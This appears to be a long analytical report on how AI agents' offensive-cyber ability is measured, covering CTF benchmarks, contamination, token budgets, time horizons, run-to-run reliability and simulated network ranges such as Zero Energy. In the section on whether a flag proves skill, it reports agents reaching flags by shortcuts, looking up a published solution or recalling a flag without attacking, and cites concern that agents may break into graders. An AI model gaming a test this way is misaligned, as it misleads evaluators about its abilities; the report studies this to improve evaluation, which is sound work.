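*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a good example of current practice. The AI company Reflection published it in November to report on Beam, a model that anyone can download and run. Reflection tested Beam and several comparable models on 50 private challenges from Irregular (40 Atomic Tasks and 10 long scenarios). Each model could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge.

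| Tier | Number of challenges | Beam's result | Results across the models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 9 solved | Most models solved all or nearly all |
| Medium | 21 | About half solved | Roughly half to two-thirds solved |
| Hard | 14 | Second-highest number solved | Between 1 and 6 solved |
| Expert | 1 | Not solved | One model solved it |

Beam's total score does not show that it came second on hard challenges but failed five easy ones, in a tier that most of its competitors nearly completed. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed a similar pattern on Google DeepMind's challenges. Beam may have failed the easy challenges because Reflection removed collections of exploits and malware from its training data, which could have left gaps in its knowledge of standard techniques. Reflection did not test this explanation.

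Reflection nevertheless writes that Beam "reliably handles routine, well-scoped exploitation". A 64% success rate on easy challenges is weak support for the word "reliably". The report's section on cyber offense also doesn't give the number of attempts per challenge, so readers can't tell from the count of solved challenges whether the model would solve the same ones again.

Irregular separately evaluated Beam and reported average success rates ranging from 43% to 60% across categories of individual tasks. Beam completed none of the long scenarios.

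Reflection also acknowledges that the score depends partly on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, and that it had not tuned its harness for cybersecurity. The challenges ran in isolated environments without active defenders, and they did not test whether the model could maintain a foothold, find new flaws at scale or attack hardened real targets. Reflection concludes that these limits don't change its overall assessment. But anyone can download Beam and build a better harness for it, so its score is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what a determined attacker could get from it.

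### The rise in scores

The top Cybench score rose unevenly from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models still scored below 25% in late 2024, and much of the improvement came in the second half of 2025, when success on Irregular's hard tasks also rose sharply. Because results jumped at the same time on a public suite and a private one, the gains probably reflect at least some improvement in ability.

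The exact size of the rise is less certain. Many of the Cybench scores came from developers' own reports, which often covered only some of the tasks. Irregular says some older scores include a downward adjustment for contamination, the presence of tasks or their solutions in training data. Irregular attributes the jump on its own tasks to better harnesses and tools as well as better models.

Effort limits can matter more than a model's release date. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, August 2026) reports results for six models that were among the strongest available at the time of testing, with each attempt limited to $3 of model use. The median model found the flag in 36% of its Cybench runs, less than half the record from the previous November.

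Cybench also has little room left to measure improvement, since a model that scores 82% has only about seven of the 40 tasks left to solve. If we treat those tasks as a sample of professional puzzles in general, that score has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points in either direction. Extra runs would reduce the effect of luck on each task, but they would not make the 40 tasks more representative. We can therefore still use Cybench to show that a model is strong, but not to determine which of two strong models is better.

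Live competitions have produced similar results. In 2025, an agent from the security company Alias Robotics solved 19 of 20 challenges in a contest between AI systems and people. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that contests built from separate puzzles are now "a solved game" for well-designed agents. They work at Alias Robotics, which sells the agent, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion.

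*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) is more cautious, listing several kinds of puzzle that still resisted leading agents in July 2026. These include new mathematical cryptography, custom-built logic, and race conditions, which are flaws that appear only when events happen in a particular order. It found the same weak points in live competitions and in benchmarks. Models have improved since then, so they may now be able to solve some of these kinds of puzzle.

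### Does a flag prove skill?

A correct flag shows that an agent obtained the answer, but not how. Milner and colleagues studied the full record of commands and outputs from 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges in four suites, with about one attempt per model and challenge. They used two AI judges from different developers to look for the moment when the agent actually attacked the target, and compared it with when the flag first appeared. Security researchers then rechecked a sample of 92 attempts and agreed with about 94% of the verdicts that a solve was genuine and 87% of the verdicts that an agent had reached the flag without a demonstrated attack.

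The agents found 1,056 flags, 73% of which followed a real attack. For another 11%, the agent worked out the flag by reasoning without visibly carrying out the attack, and human reviewers accepted the reasoning. The remaining 16% had neither a real attack nor accepted reasoning behind them. The table shows the median result for the six models on each suite.

| Suite | Runs in which the agent found the flag | Share of those flags that followed a real attack |
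|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% |
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

Most of the unsupported flags, 151 in all, were exposed in the test environment, while 17 were ones the agent remembered or looked up. In one of the 17, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to its target, so it searched the organizers' public files and found a written solution that included the flag. In another case, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it was supposed to examine, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag anyway.

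Both agents took a shortcut after the test environment malfunctioned. An agent that can't reach its target has no honest way to succeed, so a faulty set-up will produce shortcuts even if the puzzle is sound. Across all the models, 31% of the flags from Cybench were unsupported, but the share might be lower in a test where every target works.

When Milner and colleagues counted only flags that followed a real attack, the six models' scores fell by similar amounts, between 17% and 23%, but the ranking changed because some models had been close together. One false solve among 40 tasks barely changes a model's average, but if it is the model's hardest solve, the reported peak is wrong. Evaluators who report a hardest solve should therefore check the record of that attempt by hand.

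Some shortcuts, such as finding a password in an unprotected file, would also work for a real attacker. But a flag in the wrong folder may be there only because the benchmark's developers made a mistake, in which case finding it reveals little about how the agent would do elsewhere.

Contamination is harder to detect than exposure. A model that remembers a published solution can still carry out the attack step by step, and the record would look like a genuine solve. The 17 cases of remembered or looked-up flags are therefore a minimum. Zhang and colleagues chose recent tasks to reduce this problem, and nearly half of the tasks came out after the training cutoffs of all but one of the models they tested. Today's models have training data from long after 2024, so those tasks no longer offer that protection.

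*CTFusion* (2026) enters agents in live competitions, whose challenges don't yet have published solutions. Milner and colleagues report that its agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in an older suite but only 6.3% of those in live competitions. The live challenges may also have been harder, so contamination may not explain the whole gap. There is more direct evidence that public solutions can raise scores. Adding web search to an agent raised its score from about 13% to 24%, and several of the flags it submitted came from public solutions.

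Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that security tests have weaknesses of their own, so an agent skilled at exploiting weaknesses may find it easier to break into the grading system than to solve the task. They suggest planting secret random strings in places where an honest solver would have no reason to look. If one of these strings appears in an agent's output, the testers know that they can't trust the score. They also want suites to change their tasks regularly.

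### Errors and the last few points

A difficult puzzle gives an agent many chances to make mistakes and fix them, but a score of 0 or 1 doesn't record whether it did. The Shanghai laboratory's February 2026 update briefly reports that agents on Cybench tended to succeed on their first approach or not at all, and that they usually failed to debug their work or change strategy after an error. That would be an important weakness in a long attack. But the update gives no numbers for this behavior. It also doesn't list the Cybench tests among its new cyber experiments, so the description may apply to older models.

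The harness can also cause this kind of failure. The original Cybench agent could see only the task description, its last three responses and their results. It could easily repeat an approach that had failed five steps earlier, because it had no record of the attempt. A test with this agent would underestimate how well the same model could recover from errors with a better memory.

Long competitions offer some evidence about persistence. In October 2025 the industrial security company Dragos held a 48-hour contest with more than 1,000 teams. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alias Robotics' agent reached 10,000 points faster than any human team, led the contest between hours 7 and 8, and had solved 32 of the 34 challenges after about 20 hours. It had solved neither of the last two when its operators stopped it at hour 24, and it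 finished sixth.

In their later paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call this a "last 5% problem" and write that the final 1,000 points took another 24 hours. The agent never earned those points, although the wording suggests that it did so slowly. They came from one challenge that only the top three human teams solved. The eventual winners had the same score as the agent at hour 24 and needed part of the second day to solve that challenge. Nobody solved the other challenge.

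The contest is therefore poor evidence that AI agents lack stamina. It was a single run, and nobody knows what the agent would have done with the second day. The agent also did not work fully independently, since people fetched the challenges, submitted the flags and gave it a little guidance, and it used every available hint.

Alias Robotics then improved the agent's error recovery and its ability to save progress, and entered it in Neurogrid, a contest for AI teams. It won, solving 41 of 45 challenges. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues emphasize that it averaged 787 points per hour over 43 hours, but it had scored 20,842 of its 33,917 points by the sixth hour. Its pace then fell from about 3,500 points per hour to about 350.

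Sensible competitors solve the easy challenges first, so the remaining ones get harder as the contest goes on. A tenfold slowdown may therefore reflect harder challenges rather than fatigue. To separate persistence from difficulty, a tester would have to give agents tasks that need many hours of work but contain no especially hard step. Contests made of separate puzzles contain few such tasks.

### What the puzzles leave out

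A CTF version of the attack on the dental clinics would give the agent the address of a computer, an assurance that it can be hacked, and a flag that shows when the job is done. The gang would have none of these, so it would have to find out which clinics use the vulnerable software, decide when to give up on a clinic, and judge whether the files it had copied were worth anything.

PACEbench gives some idea of how much it helps an agent to know that its target is vulnerable. All ten models in the Shanghai laboratory's results scored lower on groups of machines, which often included harmless ones, than on a single machine with a known flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score on single machines, 0.59 out of 1, but scored only 0.37 on groups. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.47 to 0.16, dropping from second place to sixth. Groups are harder for other reasons too, but the report describes agents getting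 stuck investigating harmless machines. An agent's score on targets it knows to be vulnerable can therefore be a poor guide to how it would do in a network where it has to find the vulnerable machines itself.

Organizers also fix capture-the-flag challenges in advance, whereas real opponents adapt, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note in their account of the Dragos contest. PACEbench includes three targets behind firewalls, but its results for them are unclear. According to the text of its report, no model got past any firewall, but the table of scores shows one success each for three models. Even a clear result would be little evidence of how models would fare against human defenders, since a firewall doesn't investigate an alert or lock an intruder out of the network.

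When Milner and colleagues sorted the agents' actions by attack stage, 52% were reconnaissance and less than 2% came after the break-in. Most of these later actions consisted of reading the flag.

Finally, competition organizers want puzzles that are interesting to solve, and many real targets aren't. Alias Robotics' agent also examined the systems of a heat pump manufacturer, a target that a hacking competition would probably have rejected as too easy. The agent found password files exposed online, cracked passwords that had only outdated protection, and gained enough access to change heating settings remotely. Alias Robotics reported the problems in June 2025, and the company still hadn't fixed them more than 120 days later.

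## Experiments that repeat runs and raise budgets

Hacking contests rarely show whether an agent stalled because it couldn't keep working effectively or because the remaining puzzles were too hard. Controlled experiments can show this better, because testers can run a model on the same task several times to measure its reliability, and can raise its budget to see whether it uses the extra time well.

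### What larger budgets revealed

Until late 2025, testers had little reason to pay for long runs, because larger budgets raised costs but did little to improve results. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that this had changed. Each had tested models from before and during November 2025 on a selection of private cyber tasks, with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step by the agent, such as running a command and reading the output.

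Both older and newer models solved more tasks with larger token budgets, and the newer models gained more. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that it had too few runs to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that it can't say how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the harness.

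A "hardest task solved" result therefore depends partly on persistence. A model that couldn't work productively beyond 10 million tokens would have failed the tasks that were solved after that point, however good it was at each step. A tester who stopped every run there would also have missed those successes and might have reported a lower peak.

Late success can also come from repeated fresh starts rather than sustained work, though. A run of 50 million tokens has room for many fresh starts, and the agent learned from the test whether it had succeeded, so it could keep trying new ideas until one worked. One way to check is to compare a long run with several short ones that have the same total budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. On TerminalBench, a set of practical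 command-line tasks, a single 10-million-token run solved 66% of the tasks on average, while ten 1-million-token runs solved 72% in at least one run.

Splitting the budget into short runs helped on TerminalBench only when the total was large enough for each run to make progress. It helped newer models less, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run. This suggests that newer models do more in a long run than start over. The comparison did not include the cyber tasks, where the results may be different.

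### Gains in reach and reliability

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, also analyzed its results for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model had made five attempts at each of 71 CTF challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The analysis divided progress into three parts:

- Reach is the share of challenges that a model solved in at least two of its five attempts.
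- Reliability is how often a model succeeded on the challenges within its reach.
- Efficiency is how few tokens it needed to solve them.

For a challenge of average difficulty, the chance that it was within reach rose by 49 percentage points along the fitted trend from the oldest model to the newest. The success rate on challenges within reach rose by 22 points, and the number of output tokens needed fell to about a quarter. The gains in reach and reliability were largest on the harder challenges.

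This is direct evidence that reliability on cyber puzzles has been rising along with peak difficulty, but it reveals little about rare successes. A challenge counts towards a model's reliability only if the model solves it at least twice in five attempts, so measured reliability on any one challenge can't be lower than 40%. The analysis therefore mostly excludes challenges that a model solves once in 20 attempts, where peak and average performance differ most.

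AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models, though better on average, did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Neither defenders nor attackers can therefore assume that a new model will be at least as good as the old one at every kind of attack.

All ten models were still improving noticeably at 50 million tokens. METR (2026) notes that testers often report the score at which performance levels off, which has no clear meaning if performance never levels off. By that standard, AISI had not yet found these models' peaks.

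### The cost of a success

For an attacker who can retry freely, a low success rate matters less than the total cost. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore recommends that testers also report cost per success, and gives two examples from tests of a leading model. On a challenge about the misuse of a cryptographic scheme, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On a challenge that combined lateral movement with the use of a publicly known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at an average of $40.18 per run, or $965 per success.

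Irregular argues that testers should treat challenges like these as practically solved. The exact costs are uncertain, because a very low success rate is usually estimated from a handful of successes. Two successes in 120 runs, for instance, would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 6%. At $3.81 per run, each success could then cost anywhere from $65 to $1,900, though many criminals could afford even the higher figure.

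Failed runs account for nearly all of the $965. A successful run on the lateral movement challenge cost $7.15 on average because it ended when the agent reached its goal, while failed runs could continue to the limit of 1,000 turns. If every success had come within the first $10 of spending, stopping all runs at $10 would have limited the cost to at most about $240 per success.

The limit on each run therefore strongly affects the cost per success. The table shows this for an imaginary challenge, assuming for simplicity that every run costs the full amount allowed.

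| Limit per run | Runs that succeed | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1% | $100 |
| $5 | 20% | $25 |
| $20 | 30% | $67 |
| $100 | 35% | $286 |

With a $1 limit, nearly all the money goes on runs that end before the agent can finish. Raising the limit to $5 lets many of those runs succeed. Above $5, most of the extra money pays for runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error or followed a dead end. Raising the limit lowers the average cost per success only while each additional success costs less than the current average. Between $5 and $20, each additional success costs $150, so the average rises.

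AISI and Irregular found this fall and rise on their own difficult challenges. They suggest that testers look for the lowest point of the curve, to estimate capability without overspending. That would give a good estimate of what an attack costs, but it could miss the peak difficulty. In the example, a tester who stopped at $5 would miss three-sevenths of the successes available at $100, possibly including those on the hardest tasks.

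Like pass@k, cost per success is a poor guide when a failed attempt can alert the defenders. Prices also change, so Irregular suggests that testers report tokens as well as dollars. A challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year.

A challenge that no run solves has no cost per success, so Irregular wants testers to say how much they spent before giving up. Failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence of inability than failure after $2.

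*Beyond Success Rate* found that agents solved more Cybench puzzles when given more computing, but their ability to investigate attacks from security records did not improve in the same way. If that holds more widely, larger computing budgets may favor attackers over the analysts who investigate them.

### Cyber time horizons

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, applies METR's time horizons to AISI's own CTF challenges. The calculation has four steps:

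1. Find out how long each task takes a human expert. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.
2. Run each model on the tasks. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models released at different times.
3. Fit a curve that relates success to task length, and read off the length at which the success rate is 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.
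4. Compare the horizons of the best models over time to estimate how quickly the horizon doubles.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated an 80% doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, which suggests that the rapid growth is not specific to AISI's puzzles.

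AISI's November 2025 estimate had been slower, with both the 50% and 80% horizons doubling every 8 months. If both horizons double at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same, so reliability lags behind peak ability by a fixed delay between reaching 50% success on tasks of a given length and reaching 80%. Suppose the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is within the range METR found for software. It would have to double twice to reach the current 50% horizon, which would take 16 months at the November rate, or a little over nine months if both horizons doubled at the February rate.

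*BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task lengths from AI performance instead of human timings, found a similar pattern across several benchmarks. The 80% horizon was about 40 minutes, a third of the 50% horizon, and the two grew at similar rates. This is weaker support than it seems, because the method appears to give each AI model a single ability score, which would tend to make the two horizons rise together regardless of how the agents performed.

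By May, two models had far exceeded the trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the suite's six longest tasks, each of which takes an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the suite could no longer show the task length at which these models become unreliable. Both models were less reliable on the simulated network "The Last Ones", which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

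Without the token limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate horizons. But the limit means the horizon partly reflects how efficiently a model uses tokens.

Doubling the horizon also may not represent the same improvement at every length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relationship between human time and difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of AISI's cyber tasks, doubling times that include the period when horizons were short may exaggerate the progress made then.

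### Horizons with larger budgets

AISI later estimated 80% horizons with a budget of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. It found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with how long the task takes a person. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the failures look like a lack of ability. For example, no model AISI tested could complete "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens.

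AISI also found that progress among models released over the previous year looked about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured 50% horizons on 291 tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had horizons of about three hours with 2 million tokens. With 10 million tokens, the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose to 10.5 hours. Lyptus estimated that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

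| Model or group | Success rate | Horizon with the smaller budget | Horizon with the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model (AISI) | 80% | About 40 minutes (2.5 million tokens) | About 4 hours (50 million tokens) |
| Leading models in mid-2026 (AISI) | 80% | About 2 hours (2.5 million tokens) | About 14 hours (50 million tokens) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (Lyptus) | 50% | 3.1 hours (2 million tokens) | 10.5 hours (10 million tokens) |

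In each row, the choice of budget changes the horizon by more than a year of progress would at Lyptus's slower rate, so a horizon published without its budget is almost impossible to interpret. The 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation unless AISI has added longer tasks since May, when the longest task in its suite was 12 hours.

The jump in Lyptus's results may have a second cause. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a short summary of the study, describes the test with 10 million tokens as a rerun of the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If so, the model got a second chance as well as a larger budget. An agent with an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt would solve 75% of tasks on average if it could retry each failure once, even with the same token budget per attempt. Rerunning the failures with 2 million tokens would show how much of the jump came from the second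 chance.

Earlier work shows how much the method can affect the estimated horizon. In June 2025 the researcher Sean Peters estimated a 50% horizon of only 6 minutes for the best models of the time, with a doubling time of about five months. Each model attempted each task once, and the estimates of human time relied heavily on AI. Comparing the 6 minutes directly with Lyptus's three hours for models released in February 2026 would imply that the horizon doubled about every two months. Neither study found progress that fast, so much of the difference probably comes from changes in tasks, timings and budgets.

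### Differences between tasks and between runs

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that each task has its own probability of success for a given agent, and that the agent's overall success rate is the average of those probabilities. A model can therefore have an 80% horizon without succeeding 80% of the time on each task of that length. The table compares two imaginary agents on ten tasks of the same length.

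| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on each task | 100% on eight tasks, 0% on two | 80% on all ten |
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Expected number of tasks solved in all five runs | 8 | 3.3 |
| Expected number of tasks solved at least once in five runs | 8 | Almost 10 |

Retries would help Agent B but not Agent A. Both have the same horizon, and only repeated runs of the same tasks can distinguish them.

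An average near 100% is easier to interpret because it leaves little room for either kind of variation. Mythos Preview could solve AISI's six longest tasks, and did so reliably.

### How consistent are agents from run to run?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently.

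This seems to contradict the rising reliability on AISI's puzzles, but the two studies measured different things. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the consistency of an agent's results on a task as

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that progresses from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore falls from 1 to 0. In a customer-service agent that might be a real drawback, since users no longer know what to expect. In a hacking agent it is an increase in danger.

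Consistency of results also makes up only one-ninth of the overall reliability score. The rest covers things like whether an agent takes its steps in the same order each time, how well it handles rephrased instructions, and how well it judges its own chances of success. Most of these would matter little to the victim of an attack. McFadyen and colleagues' measure, the success rate on tasks a model can already solve, is closer to what matters in an attack.

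Three other experiments, none of which tested hacking, recorded how many tasks an agent solved in all five of its runs, in some of them or in none. *AgentLens* (2026) tested GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, on 32 software scenarios. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested a Claude Sonnet model on 87 tasks, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 tasks that involved operating a computer.

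| Agent | Solved in every run | Solved in some runs | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 15 (47%) | 16 (50%) | 1 (3%) |
| Claude Sonnet | 12 (14%) | 12 (14%) | 63 (72%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42 (84%) | 2 (4%) | 6 (12%) |

GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet were consistent on only about half of the tasks they had solved at least once. An average can hide this inconsistency. GLM-5.1's overall quality score typically varied by only about one point out of 100 from run to run, even though half of the scenarios had inconsistent results.

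GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, solved 42 of the 44 tasks within its reach every time. The difference may be due as much to the tasks as to the model. On Irregular's long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, though it solved 90% of them at least once. On the computer tasks, its average success rate was 87%, and it solved 88% at least once. A model can therefore be almost perfectly consistent at everyday computer work but unpredictable in a long attack.

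Five runs are also too few to establish high reliability on any one task. An agent with an 80% chance of success would solve a task five times in a row about a third of the time, so agents may be less reliable on some tasks in the "every run" column than their results suggest. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran each pairing of coding agent and model 52 times on a single task. This shows in detail how results vary on that task, but not how the agents perform on others. Testers with a fixed budget have to choose between running more tasks and repeating each task more often.

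How much retries help an attacker also depends on why results vary between runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) investigates three possible causes: randomness in the model and its environment, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the plan an agent adopts. Ambiguous instructions probably matter less in CTF challenges, which have a clear goal. If results vary mostly because agents adopt different plans, retries are more useful, because a new attempt may avoid the mistake that ruined the last one.

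## Tests on simulated networks

An agent with a bad plan usually loses a few minutes on a puzzle, but on a cyber range, where it has to cross a whole simulated network, the mistake may not become apparent until hours later.

A simulated network tests abilities that a puzzle with a single target does not. Suppose the dental gang's agent has taken over the clerk's computer and found three passwords there. It has to work out which other machines accept them and remember what it has already tried. One password opens the server that stores X-rays, which looks promising but has no connection to the booking system, so the agent has to recognize the dead end and leave. Another password becomes useful only 20 steps later, by which time the agent may have lost track of it.

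A drawback of ranges is that each step depends on earlier ones, so an agent that gets stuck early cannot show what it could have done later.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's two early ranges imitate small, undefended networks, and both begin after the attacker has gained access. The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, runs from reconnaissance to full takeover. Cooling Tower has seven steps and targets an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs pumps and valves.

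AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave the first results for Mythos Preview in April 2026. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, the model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten, which implies that the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the token limit, so some of its failed attempts might have succeeded with a higher limit.

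Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower in April. It got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, and AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure reliability well. A score of 3 of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and 6 of 10 with a rate from 26% to 88%, so the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger.

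Cooling Tower has less than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, but it went unsolved for longer and the newer checkpoint completed it less often. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to how hard a range is.

At this point the complaint about peak difficulty applied fairly well to the ranges. A model could accurately be called "the first model to complete The Last Ones" even though it failed most of the time, although AISI published the failures too. By August, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls and national AI capability, autonomous intrusion into a weakly defended company network was no longer confined to a few closed models.

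### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range and, unlike its earlier ones, has no weak route deliberately left for models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit its own route through a company network whose security design has been reviewed by experts. AISI spent five months on the range, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

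*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the simulated network of an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has three separately managed parts, for corporate systems, administration and research. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and endpoint protection (software that looks for malicious activity on each machine). The agent started with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave it no other guidance.

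| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Every completed run of both Astra models succeeded, so their costs did not include failed attempts, which accounted for most of the cost per success in Irregular's examples.

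AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasizes that the models found attack paths nobody had deliberately placed in the network. They formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. A year before, Irregular had listed difficulty recovering from errors and abandoning dead ends among the main weaknesses of AI agents. An agent would probably need to do both reasonably well to finish a 15-hour attack on a network like this one.

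### Why every completed run succeeded

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, never solved Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested in November, solved it every time. Reporting only whether each model had ever solved the range would have given readers nearly the same picture as reporting success rates. Peak difficulty and reliability rose together on this range, which counts against the claim that a peak score usually hides poor reliability.

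The test conditions help explain why there were so few intermediate results. No defender was watching, so a failed idea used up only time and tokens. An agent that keeps producing sensible new ideas can therefore succeed in every run even if most of its ideas fail. The 12 successes show that the agent recovered from its mistakes, but it may still have made many in each run.

The token budget also affects how reliable a model appears. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Unless the agent had used fewer tokens, at least half of its runs would have failed under the 50-million-token limit that AISI has used for puzzles, and the model would have looked unreliable. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

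Twelve successes also don't rule out failures. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time. More importantly, all the runs attacked the same network, so they don't measure breadth, such as how many of 12 different companies the model could break into.

AISI also misconfigured the router, which let the agent make its connections appear to come from inside the network. The agent could then reach protected services without first breaking into the machines at the edge. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", as if the attacker already had a foothold. The results are therefore weak evidence about breaking in from outside, although real networks contain configuration errors too. They are better evidence about what happens afterwards. The next version of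 Zero Energy will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start from a foothold inside it.

Several other features made the range easier than a well-run company network. It had no security staff and no automated incident response. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked poorly inside the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't describe what the public versions would do.

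Other features made the test harder, or at least kept the scores down. The network was small and new, without the forgotten old systems and careless users that give attackers a way into many real companies. The agents had no internet access. AISI says better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

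"Hardened" has no fixed meaning in these reports. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", in tests that mostly used real software and devices. AISI found that the same model broke into a hardened network every time. Both findings can be right, because a network with strong protections overall can still have a weakness in how its parts fit together. The difference in meaning matters because OpenAI's "Critical" rating refers to hardened targets. Constantin reports that AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support that rating.

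### Scenarios with several possible routes

CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long scenarios, offers more variety than a single network. Irregular starts from a real incident and identifies the decisions the attacker faced. It then draws an attack tree, which shows the possible routes to the goal and what each requires, and builds a new private environment around it. Some scenarios include simulated employees who may fall for a deception, and monitoring tools that react to the agent's actions.

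Models that score almost the same on shorter tests can perform very differently on the scenarios, which are longer attacks. On Irregular's individual network-attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 100%. On the scenarios, their average success rates were 27% and 59%.

Reliability rose along with reach on the simulated networks, but stayed lower than on Zero Energy. If all ten scenarios count equally in its average, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in about 66% of its attempts at the nine it solved at least once. The same calculation for an earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol on 11 scenarios gives about 44%.

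Smaller budgets, reactive monitoring and mistakes that the agent can't undo could all explain this. CyScenarioBench records several kinds of failure, such as losing track of the situation, choosing the wrong branch and troubleshooting badly. But Irregular concedes that its measurement of how errors accumulate is still coarse, and its report on GPT-6 Astra gives only success rates for the scenarios. Counts of each kind of failure would be more direct evidence about error recovery.

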